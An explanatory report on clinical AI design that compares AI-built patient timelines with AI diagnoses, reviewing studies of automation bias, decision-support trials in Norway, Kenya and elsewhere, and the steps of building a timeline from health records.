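Without AI, the clinicians showed no sign of bias. When the biased model gave recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same model gave flags instead, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither clearly different from 1. Results were similar for participants without clinical expertise.

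Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. There is strong evidence that flags have less influence, since the fall from 2.82 to 0.87 in the biased groups is far too large to be chance. The evidence that flags reduce the racial disparity is weaker, because finding no clear bias with flags doesn't show that there is less bias with flags than with recommendations. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25), but that the corresponding difference for Muslim men probably isn't (p ≈ 0.03).

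The most encouraging result is that the unbiased flags influenced clinicians but the biased ones did not, which looks like appropriate reliance. The researchers suggest that the biased model favoured the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. However, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 has borderline statistical significance, and people without clinical expertise didn't clearly follow either kind of flag. People may simply pay less attention to flags, whether the flags are right or wrong.

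Softer wording may protect clinicians from wrong output, but it can also lead them to neglect correct output. Clinicians followed the unbiased model less when its advice came as a flag (1.57 against 2.74), so they made less use of that advice if it was good. The experiment measured disparities between groups of callers, not whether each decision was correct, so it can't show which effect is larger.

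The experiment has two further limits as evidence about timelines. Both wordings included a conclusion about the caller, "risk of violence", and one put it more forcefully than the other. The participants also had the whole call summary, so they could disregard the flag and judge from the facts. A doctor facing a record of several thousand items can't do that, and depends on the tool for the facts.

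### A summary tool with no AI in it

The Norwegian DigiTeam trial tested a record that comes closer to a patient timeline. In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) randomised 93 physicians to three versions of a digital record, and 90 provided data. One version contained the notes from a single source, which was the general practice in two of the patient cases and the hospital in the other, according to the trial's registration, University Hospital of North Norway's *Digitally Supported Person-centered Care Systems (DignityCare)*. Another contained notes from general practice, hospital and municipal care services. The DigiTeam version added summaries and visual displays to these notes.

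Each physician reviewed the records of three real patients, with identifying details changed, and wrote a case summary and a care plan for each. According to slides from the project (Berntsen, Steinsbekk and colleagues, 2025, in *Dignity Care*), a geriatrician, an experienced GP and a younger GP wrote an ideal answer, which the team broke into separate statements. Physicians earned one point for each statement their answer included, up to 67.

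| Comparison | Difference in score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Several sources against one source | 0.5 (−2.3 to 3.3) |
| DigiTeam against several sources | 6.49 (3.2 to 9.8) |
| DigiTeam against one source | 6.95 (3.7 to 10.2) |

Access to more notes made little or no difference. The summaries and displays raised scores by about a tenth of the maximum, and the physicians took no longer.

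*Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) describes displays that included timelines. The opening page had three parts: what matters to the patient, a short medical history, and a list of health problems with the main healthcare contacts for each marked along a timeline. Another page listed key medical events, newest first. Links in the summaries opened the original notes.

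However, one of the researchers, a physician with experience in general practice, wrote most of the summaries by hand before the trial, and AI wrote none of them. The result therefore indicates what physicians might gain from summaries that a doctor carefully prepared from records of 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages. An AI tool would have to match that doctor's selection of information to offer the same benefit. In *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases*, Emén, Broks and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over this time-consuming work eventually, but think automatic summaries still need improvement.

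The trial also tested the timeline as part of a package, so the timeline may not explain the whole gain. The physicians spent more time on the page about the patient's circumstances and wishes (24% of the total) than on any other. Some of that page came from the researchers' interviews with patients, whereas the other two groups had only the notes. Since the task included identifying what mattered to the patient, some of the extra points may have come from this information rather than a better display. The team also registered the trial in August 2025, eight months after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose the main outcome in advance.

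The trial also provides little evidence about automation bias. The researchers planted no errors in the summaries. Physicians earned points for including the right statements, and the summaries already contained many of them, so a physician who copied a summary without checking it could have scored well.

The usage logs give some idea of how much the physicians checked. On average, the 29 physicians with DigiTeam opened 8.3 notes and 2.9 links per patient, from records covering up to 27 years. They all saw the patients in the same order, and the average number of links they opened fell from 5.8 for the first patient to 2.0 for the second and 0.9 for the third. They may have come to trust the summaries or been tired, or the later patients may have raised fewer questions. The logs can't separate these explanations, but growing trust is the one a hospital should worry about, because it would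 probably continue after the first day.

DigiTeam's development also shows how a display with no diagnosis from the software can mislead. In an early version, the team copied passages about care plans from the notes onto a timeline. Berntsen and colleagues report that physicians liked having a timeline but found the choice of passages inconsistent and couldn't tell the reason for each plan. The team replaced the passages with simple markers for the main healthcare contacts. Some physicians then assumed that the markers showed every contact. One GP said he used them to see how often a problem had been in focus, which an incomplete set of markers couldn't show. The team kept the selective markers because marking every contact might have overcrowded the page.

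Both choices are defensible, but the second could have serious consequences for the invented patient. A routine blood pressure check would hardly count as a main contact for back pain or diabetes. A doctor who believed the markers were complete would have no reason to suspect that a nurse had recorded a weight in June.

### Evidence shown together with a diagnosis or a risk score

Some designers show both the evidence and the AI's conclusion on the same screen so that, in principle, the clinician can check the conclusion. The results so far are not very reassuring, though the studies are small.

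Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that reads notes about a child and underlines sentences describing behaviour relevant to autism. It labels each underlined sentence with one of seven criteria from DSM-5, the American psychiatric diagnostic manual. For example, it labels "He does not interact much with other children" as A1, one of the criteria for social communication. It then counts the criteria that the text appears to meet and suggests, above the list of behaviours, whether the child has autism.

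Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They made 42 decisions under each condition and were right in 57.1% with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that could be chance. The decisions made with the software divide as follows:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
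|---|---|---|
| All participants | 62.5% (20 of 32) | 40.0% (4 of 10) |
| Medical training completed | 56.3% (9 of 16) | 66.7% (4 of 6) |
| Still in training | 68.8% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |

The last row rests on only four decisions, and the cases that the software got wrong may have been hard for everyone, so it doesn't prove that trainees will follow anything the software shows them. In one of those cases, a child the researchers called River, three of six participants decided correctly without the software and two of six did with it, a difference of only one decision.

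The researchers had meant to remove any mention of the diagnosis from River's notes, but missed a sentence stating that River had autism. The software wrongly suggested that River did not. Four of the six participants who used the software made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who worked without it. This suggests that people miss decisive sentences in long notes whether or not an AI has misled them, which is an argument for a tool that can reliably find such sentences.

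On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' confidence averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. So the underlined evidence didn't make them noticeably more doubtful of wrong suggestions.

Everyone who used the software in this study saw a suggested diagnosis, so the study didn't test descriptive output on its own. A third condition, with the underlining but no suggestion, would have separated their effects. Even that condition would not have been neutral, because every underlined sentence would carry the label of an autism criterion, and a reader could add up the labels and arrive at the software's answer without seeing it. A timeline that showed the invented patient's weight loss under the heading "signs of pancreatic cancer" would have the same problem.

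AICare, a system for kidney specialists and obstetricians in China, looks more like a timeline, but it mainly plots the model's judgements rather than recorded facts. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report that doctors they consulted early on rejected single risk scores because these did not show how the disease had developed. The system therefore draws a curve of the model's risk estimates across the patient's visits, either for death within a year in dialysis patients or for premature birth. Users can add test results such as haemoglobin to the same chart. The system also displays a ranked list of the factors behind the estimate and a "diagnostic recommendation" written by an LLM.

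Sixteen participants, among them nurses and medical students, assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain display of the same data.

| Measure | With AICare | Without AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 41.55 | 47.49 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Accuracy (8 participants only) | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.619), unlike the differences in workload and confidence. With eight participants and five patients each, 29 of 40 assessments were correct with AICare, against 25 of 40 without it. A study this small could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. The five senior participants were more accurate with AICare (80% against 56%) and the three juniors were less accurate (60% against 73.3%), but these groups are too small to support any conclusion about experience.

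Participants in the study felt more confident, though no one had yet shown that they were more accurate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this confidence to the chance to check the AI's reasoning, and some users did check it. One chief physician noticed that the LLM had listed a digestive disease as a factor although its recorded value was zero, and said that doctors can't trust a system that contradicts common sense. A wrong risk curve supported by plausible test results would be much harder to notice than an error like that.

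A larger set of results suggests that supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave unaided with the answers they gave with an LLM's help. The analysis separates LLM answers that came with a citation the physicians judged to be supportive from those that didn't:

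| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: physician adopted the LLM's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The citations helped physicians accept good advice but made them much worse at rejecting bad advice. The physicians themselves judged whether each citation supported its answer, so the effect may be partly because those who already found an answer convincing were more inclined to accept its citation. Even so, adding sources to an AI diagnosis may not protect clinicians when the diagnosis is wrong.

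A source link in a timeline is easier to check than a citation for a diagnosis. The link has to show, for example, that a nurse recorded a weight of 75 kg on 8 June, which the doctor can confirm at a glance. The citation has to support an inference, and a genuine passage can seem to support it when it doesn't. The risk with a timeline is that a doctor who finds a few links accurate will assume the whole timeline is complete, which no link can show.

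### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have given some clinicians an AI-built timeline and others an AI diagnosis for the same patients and compared their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared correct diagnostic advice with partly wrong advice, and DigiTeam compared summaries with plain notes. The claim that a timeline causes less automation bias than a diagnosis is therefore an inference, mostly from pilots and from the hotline experiment, where both kinds of output contained a conclusion.

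One reason for the gap may be how researchers study these tools. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a paper on the roles AI information can play in complex decisions, notes that early decision-support research covered everything from gathering data to automating the decision. As machine learning improved, researchers turned to whether people rely on a model's output correctly, often using simplified tasks with a fixed set of choices. A diagnosis suits these experiments because it is either right or wrong. A timeline is harder to score because it can omit an important entry even when every entry it includes is accurate, so researchers have to decide which omissions count as errors.

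Until someone runs the trial, a designer can test each kind of output by asking whether a doctor could confirm it from the record without making a clinical judgement. "Weight 75 kg" passes. So does "down 7 kg since 12 January", if both weights have source links, and so does "more than 5% lower within six months", if the screen shows the rule. "Unexplained weight loss" fails, because someone has to decide that the new diabetes and a change of diet don't explain it. "Possible pancreatic cancer" fails more obviously. The test ensures that the doctor can catch a wrong statement by opening a note or two, but it doesn't make a timeline safe, because it can't detect a missing entry.

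Buyers should apply the same test to the whole screen, not the product's description. Leroy and colleagues write that their autism software supports clinicians in recognising behaviours "rather than producing a standalone diagnosis", but the suggested diagnosis appeared above the behaviours. A hospital that wants a tool without verdicts has to ask whether it can switch off every risk score, suggestion and ranked list. It should then check what remains on the screen for a patient whose diagnosis the hospital already knows.

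## Deciding when withholding a diagnosis does harm

Withholding diagnoses keeps a tool from misleading doctors with wrong ones, but also from correcting doctors' mistakes. Suppose the model behind the timeline could have listed a pancreatic tumour as a possibility in June, but the invented patient's family doctor reads only the timeline and carries on with diabetes tablets and back exercises. The patient then loses months because the designer chose to withhold the model's suggestion.

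The size of this cost depends on how often the model and the clinician disagree and which of them is right. Let b be the share of cases in which the model is right and the clinician, working from the timeline, is wrong. Let c be the share in which the clinician is right and the model is wrong. Showing the model's diagnosis rescues some of the first group and spoils some of the second:

net gain = b × a − c × s

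Here, a is how often clinicians switch to the model's correct answer, and s is how often they give up their own correct answer. The switching rates from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* can serve as rough values. Without a supporting citation (a = 34%, s = 8%), showing the LLM's answer would help if b were more than about a quarter of c. With a citation (a = 77%, s = 65%), b would have to be more than about 84% of c. In both cases, a model slightly less accurate than the clinician could still help.

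### How well models diagnose

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 real emergency patients in Boston. The model and the physicians worked from text in the health record at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

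| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Newer models have since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect them to do at least as well.

The paper doesn't report how often the model was right when a physician was wrong, but the totals give a range. At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and Physician 1 in 42. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the model was right in nine cases that the physician got wrong, and the physician was never right when the model was wrong. If their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, the model was right in 34 cases that the physician got wrong, and the physician was right in 25 that the model got wrong. With these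 counts and the values of a and s above, the formula gives between 3 and 10 extra correct diagnoses in 76 cases. The gain is largest when the two make different mistakes, even though the difference in their accuracy stays the same.

This is only a rough guide, because a and s come from other physicians and other cases. The Boston physicians also gave second opinions from text, without seeing the patient, while much of the work in an emergency department is deciding how urgently to act and where to send someone. Using the model to flag dangerous conditions in particular may add little, because in a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than physicians listed.

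### The argument that AI does better alone

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA that AI alone will probably outperform both doctors and doctors who use AI at tasks such as diagnosis. They reason that where AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI working together, so humans who step in to correct it are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has a financial interest in the question. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses his investment in a primary-care start-up, though doctors supervise the AI there.

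Brodeur and colleagues bring together scores that partly support the argument:

| Median score | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 74% | 34% |

On the diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 did barely better than those without it and much worse than GPT-4 alone. On the management cases, which were about what to do next for the patient, physicians with access to GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. There were few cases of either kind, and physicians with access to a model don't necessarily use it well.

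If a hospital keeps its doctors, though, a designer choosing between a timeline and a diagnosis needs to compare doctors who see the AI's diagnosis with doctors who don't, even if the AI would do better alone. In this table, the doctors with GPT-4 scored no lower than the others in either column, which doesn't support withholding the diagnosis.

The replies to the JAMA article don't defend withholding a diagnosis either. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says physicians "have to be in the loop". Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI, expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases. His main objection, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), is that the JAMA article undervalues what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches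 or beats doctors at diagnosis but want people to remain accountable for treatment, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). All these positions are compatible with a tool that shows a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. The case for a timeline has to rest on the harm that wrong diagnoses do, and Zwaan and colleagues raise the possibility that they would do as much harm coming from a person.

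### A warning system in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, stays in the background until it detects a likely mistake. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinical officer fills in part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next part.
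2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with Kenyan guidelines and instructions on what counts as serious.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer changes the entry or leaves it alone. After a change, the software checks again.

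A diagnosis marked red is a verdict, but it arrives after the officer has written down a diagnosis of their own.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 20,589 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 officers without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The main results exclude the first month, when the officers were getting used to the tool.

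| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The error rates in the middle columns are calculated from the published reductions. For diagnosis, the tool prevented one error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. Since that was 16% of the errors, the rate without the tool must have been about 35%.

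The largest reduction was in history-taking, where the alerts are mostly about missing information such as vital signs. A tool could give many of these alerts without stating a conclusion about the patient, so a designer who wants to avoid such conclusions may still get some of the benefit.

Several measures did not improve. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates of unplanned return visits and of visits to other clinics or pharmacies were also about the same. More than 60% of patients gave no follow-up answers, and the study was too small to detect a difference of half a percentage point. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

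The physicians on the panel saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages officers to write more, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool also had little effect at first. In the opening weeks, officers with AI Consult left 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached them and told each officer how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, and most of the improvement in diagnosis and treatment came after this campaign began. But a hospital that ranks clinicians by how often they resolve alerts gives them a reason to act on wrong ones. The physicians found a diagnostic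 error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. They also found one in 20.5% of the visits that ended green, so an officer who takes green to mean that the diagnosis is sound will be wrong about one time in five.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later trial of the same tool that measured patient outcomes more rigorously. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the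 tool. At most, the tool seems to prevent a modest number of bad outcomes in patients who nearly all recover anyway.

Individual patients may still benefit greatly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credited AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect she thinks she would otherwise have missed.

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 195 of the alerts in full and 573 in part, and ignored 232. The reviewers considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Officers mostly erred by making too little use of good advice, so automation bias was evidently not the main problem. A timeline that gives no advice can't remedy this underuse.

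### Withholding the diagnosis from the patient

Google's guardrailed AMIE applies the restriction at a different point. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system that interviews the patient by text without giving individual medical advice, and then gives a physician a full draft diagnosis and plan:

1. One AI agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history.
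2. Once it has some possible diagnoses, it asks questions that would help tell them apart, without telling the patient what they are.
3. It summarises the conversation and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
4. Throughout, a second agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary.
5. A third agent writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a diagnosis and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
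6. A physician reads the note alongside the transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of them, compared with 53.3% for primary care physicians with little experience and 63.3% for a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Neither group was used to the restrictions, so the comparison probably understates how well these clinicians do in ordinary practice.

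The physicians who reviewed the system's notes did not clearly improve them. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses better after the edits in four scenarios and worse in 13. This fits the prediction in JAMA, but Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the raters may have applied different standards. Many of the edits only shortened the notes, and some removed the reasons for a diagnosis. The reviewers did consistently correct details the system had made up.

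Reviewing the system's output before it reaches the patient prevents unreviewed advice, but it does not protect the physician from automation bias. In one case, the system omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen from its note and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found that conclusion reasonable. The transcript on the same screen guards against this only if the physician reads it.

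AMIE's design requires a physician's approval for every patient, while a pilot in Utah reduces physician oversight in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions on 5 October without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

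The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so a mistake will usually do limited harm. Even so, a run of good results is weak evidence about rare errors. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no errors in 100 patients about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious error, the corresponding figure is about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence to let an AI choose acne creams, but it would be a poor basis for letting one rule out cancer.

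### Evidence for and against the doctor's own idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision tools should help people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer. Miller calls this evaluative AI. The doctor suggests a diagnosis, and the tool lists the evidence for and against it. The doctor can then try another diagnosis or compare the two before making the final choice.

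In Miller's example, a skin lesion could belong to any of seven categories, and the tool highlights three likely ones without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (asymmetry, itching and a recent change of colour).

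Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that complicates the case for plain timelines. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A timeline may help a doctor keep an open mind, but it doesn't prompt the doctor to look for that evidence.

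Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach using a measure called the weight of evidence. In its usual form this is:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | diagnosis) / P(evidence | no such diagnosis)]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, if 60% of patients with a tumour had lost weight and 6% of similar patients without one had, the ratio would be 10 and the weight of this evidence, its base-10 logarithm, would be 1. In the experiments, people who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation, and relied on the AI less. But they were slightly more likely to neglect the AI when it was right.

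The method still needs a model to judge what counts as evidence and how strong it is. Its output is therefore a judgement about the patient, which a doctor can't confirm just by opening a note. The method also takes more effort, and Miller accepts that some people will ignore it. He recommends it for important decisions that people have time to think about.

The tool can help a doctor who starts from the wrong diagnosis, as long as the doctor asks it something. The invented patient's doctor may never think of the pancreas, and so never ask about it. But if the doctor asks about "mechanical back pain", the tool should list the weight loss as evidence against that diagnosis.

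### A diagnosis on request

A simpler compromise is to show the timeline and put the model's diagnosis behind a button. Doctors can form their own opinion before seeing it, and those who don't want it can leave it hidden.

If an AI gives feedback only on request, doctors who are confidently wrong have little reason to ask for it. The first version of AI Consult worked this way, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda replaced it with an automatic version partly for this reason. Those who do ask may be looking for reassurance. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases with LLMs and found that the clinicians mostly used the models to look things up or to confirm what they already thought. They often scanned the answer for one confirming detail and moved on.

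A stricter version would ask the doctor to record a diagnosis and then show the model's answer only if it differs. Doctors who are confident in their diagnosis would also see these disagreements, but there would be more interruptions.

### A rule for choosing

The formula at the start of this section can be turned into a rule for a particular clinic and a particular kind of case:

1. Decide how long the doctor has. If the patient could die or suffer lasting harm within hours, the tool should warn of a short list of dangerous conditions at once, because the doctor may not have time to work through a timeline. In other cases, the timeline comes first.
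2. Compare the model with clinicians who have the timeline, using past cases with known diagnoses. Count the cases that only the model gets right (b) and the cases that only the clinicians get right (c). The difference between the counts shows which is more accurate, and their sizes show how far the errors overlap.
3. Find out how easily a clinician can check the output. If a quick look at the record or a safe test will expose a wrong suggestion, a should be high and s low, and even a less accurate model can help. If clinicians can't check it, they can only follow it or ignore it, so a and s will be about equal and the model has to be more accurate than they are.
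4. Weight the gains and losses by the harm involved, and show the diagnosis only if the gains are larger. Where possible, show it after the clinician has recorded an opinion.

Time pressure complicates the first step because it also makes checking harder. The pathologists who had a ten-second countdown shifted their estimates further towards the AI's than those who had none. Urgent warnings therefore need a more accurate model than suggestions that clinicians have time to check, and they should cover few conditions.

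The invented patient's family doctor has days to act, so the timeline can come first. Nobody has measured b and c for patients like this one. We have some reason to expect the model's errors to differ from the doctor's, since each clinic has looked at one problem and the model would read all the notes together. But the recorded diagnoses could sway the model as they sway the doctor, leading both to make the same mistake.

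In this case, the doctor can easily check a suggestion by following source links to both weights and the HbA1c result, and can order a CT scan directly. A wrong suggestion would probably lead to an unnecessary scan and some anxious weeks, while withholding a correct one could delay treatment for a cancer. If the hospital considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

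The rule therefore favours showing the timeline, letting the doctor record a diagnosis and a plan, and displaying a warning if the plan leaves the weight loss uninvestigated. The warning should name pancreatic cancer as a possibility and show the two weights and the NICE criteria beside it. This breaks the promise that the tool will give no verdicts, but only for patients whose weight loss would otherwise have gone uninvestigated. The warning still depends on whether the software has read the June weight.

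## Building the timeline from the record

The June weight will appear on the timeline only if the software receives the nurse's note, treats the weight as worth keeping and dates it correctly. Building a timeline takes six steps, and the weight can get lost at several of them:

1. Gather the patient's documents and results.
2. Extract the events they describe.
3. Give each event an event date.
4. Merge repeated mentions of the same event.
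5. Group the events into phases.
6. Link every entry to its source.

VISTA Architect, Stanford's system for tumor boards, builds the timeline in two layers, according to Kiiskinen and colleagues. The lower layer holds the record as staff filed it, with every visit, note, measurement and prescription under its original date. An ordinary program builds this layer without an LLM, usually in a fraction of a second, so it can't contain anything an LLM made up. The upper layer holds events as they happened to the patient, and an LLM does most of the work of building it. Each event links to the items behind it in the lower layer, so anyone who doubts the LLM's version can check the original.

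To follow the steps on the invented patient, suppose the nurse at the blood pressure clinic wrote this on 8 June:

> Weight 75 kg, down 7 kg since January. Patient noticed weight loss from February. Type 2 diabetes, on tablets.

### Gathering documents and extracting events

The software can only work with the documents it receives. Kiiskinen and colleagues warn that the data export they used may lack outside laboratory results and notes from other hospitals, both of which clinicians consult. If the invented patient's physiotherapy clinic is private, the software may never receive its note. The timeline would then show the June weight and the nurse's remark about 7 kg, but no January measurement to confirm it.

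Shortening a long patient record can remove facts that the timeline needs. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, compared ways of shrinking the records of 1,000 computer-generated patients. A method that kept only a fixed window of time could not answer 53.4% of questions about which fact held on a given day, and it gave no warning of the gaps. Two methods that kept the links between facts and their sources answered every question correctly but reduced the data by less than a quarter.

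VISTA Architect splits the whole export into pieces, each about 120,000 characters long in one version, and an LLM lists the events in each piece. For every event, the model has to give a type, a description of at most 80 characters, the date it happened, the date it was first documented, and the items in the record that support it. The model is instructed to extract every scan separately, but to include laboratory values only if they are abnormal or bear on a decision.

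A filter like this is necessary, but a similar rule for weights would be risky for the invented patient. A weight of 75 kg is unremarkable for many adults and only stands out beside the 82 kg from January. If the two notes are in different pieces of the record, the model can't compare them while it is extracting events. The nurse happened to write down the loss, but if the note had contained only "75 kg", the model could reasonably have dropped it. It is safer to keep every weight at this stage and discard the uninformative ones after the software has sorted them by date.

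### Giving each event a date

The nurse's three sentences all have the note date 8 June, but they describe events from three different months. The weight was measured in June, the weight loss started in February and diabetes was diagnosed in March.

A doctor who sees weight loss first appear in June, three months after a diabetes diagnosis, may well attribute it to the patient's new diet. If the loss began in February, before the diagnosis on 16 March, a diet that the diabetes clinic recommended can't have started it, which rules out the most reassuring explanation. The cause is still uncertain, because untreated diabetes can also cause weight loss.

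Converting time phrases into dates usually starts from the date of the note. Yao, Goldner and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text*, use a program that converts "yesterday" in a note from 29 April 2022 to 28 April 2022. Similarly, "February" in a note from June presumably means February of that year.

Other phrases give a time relative to another event. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) gives the example of a pneumonia patient whose breathing improved "three days after starting treatment". The software must find the date treatment started, 15 March, and then count forward to 18 March. If it has the wrong start date, the date of the improvement will be wrong too.

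Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, build a whole timeline around such reference points. Their system works on discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when a patient leaves:

1. An LLM picks out the anchor events, such as admission, operations and the start of treatments.
2. It estimates the time between pairs of anchors.
3. It combines these estimates into a rough timeline.
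4. It compares each anchor with time-stamped entries from the hospital's data tables and corrects the time if an entry clearly refers to the same event.
5. It extracts the remaining events and places each one relative to an anchor.
6. It assembles the full timeline.
7. It checks all the events against the tables again.

In an invented stroke case, the LLM working from text alone timed a dose of a blood-thinner reversal drug at 1.5 hours after admission, but the medication table showed that a nurse gave it at 6.5 hours. Dividing the work into steps also seems to help. With DeepSeek V3.2, the full procedure recovered 49% of the events human annotators had listed, compared with 39% when the model produced the timeline in a single step.

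Table entries can also be ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues point out that a time stamp may record when someone ordered a test, took the sample or released the result. The event date for the invented patient's HbA1c should be 9 March, when the clinic took the blood, even if the laboratory reported the result on 10 March.

A timeline should leave some dates vague. Kumar and colleagues' system gives every event a single point in time, so it would have to turn "February" into something like 15 February. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, labelling each date in the discharge summaries of patients with a mental health diagnosis as exact, approximate, before admission or impossible to determine. Only a date written in the text counts as exact, and an inferred date is no more precise than the text allows, so "February" is recorded as a month.

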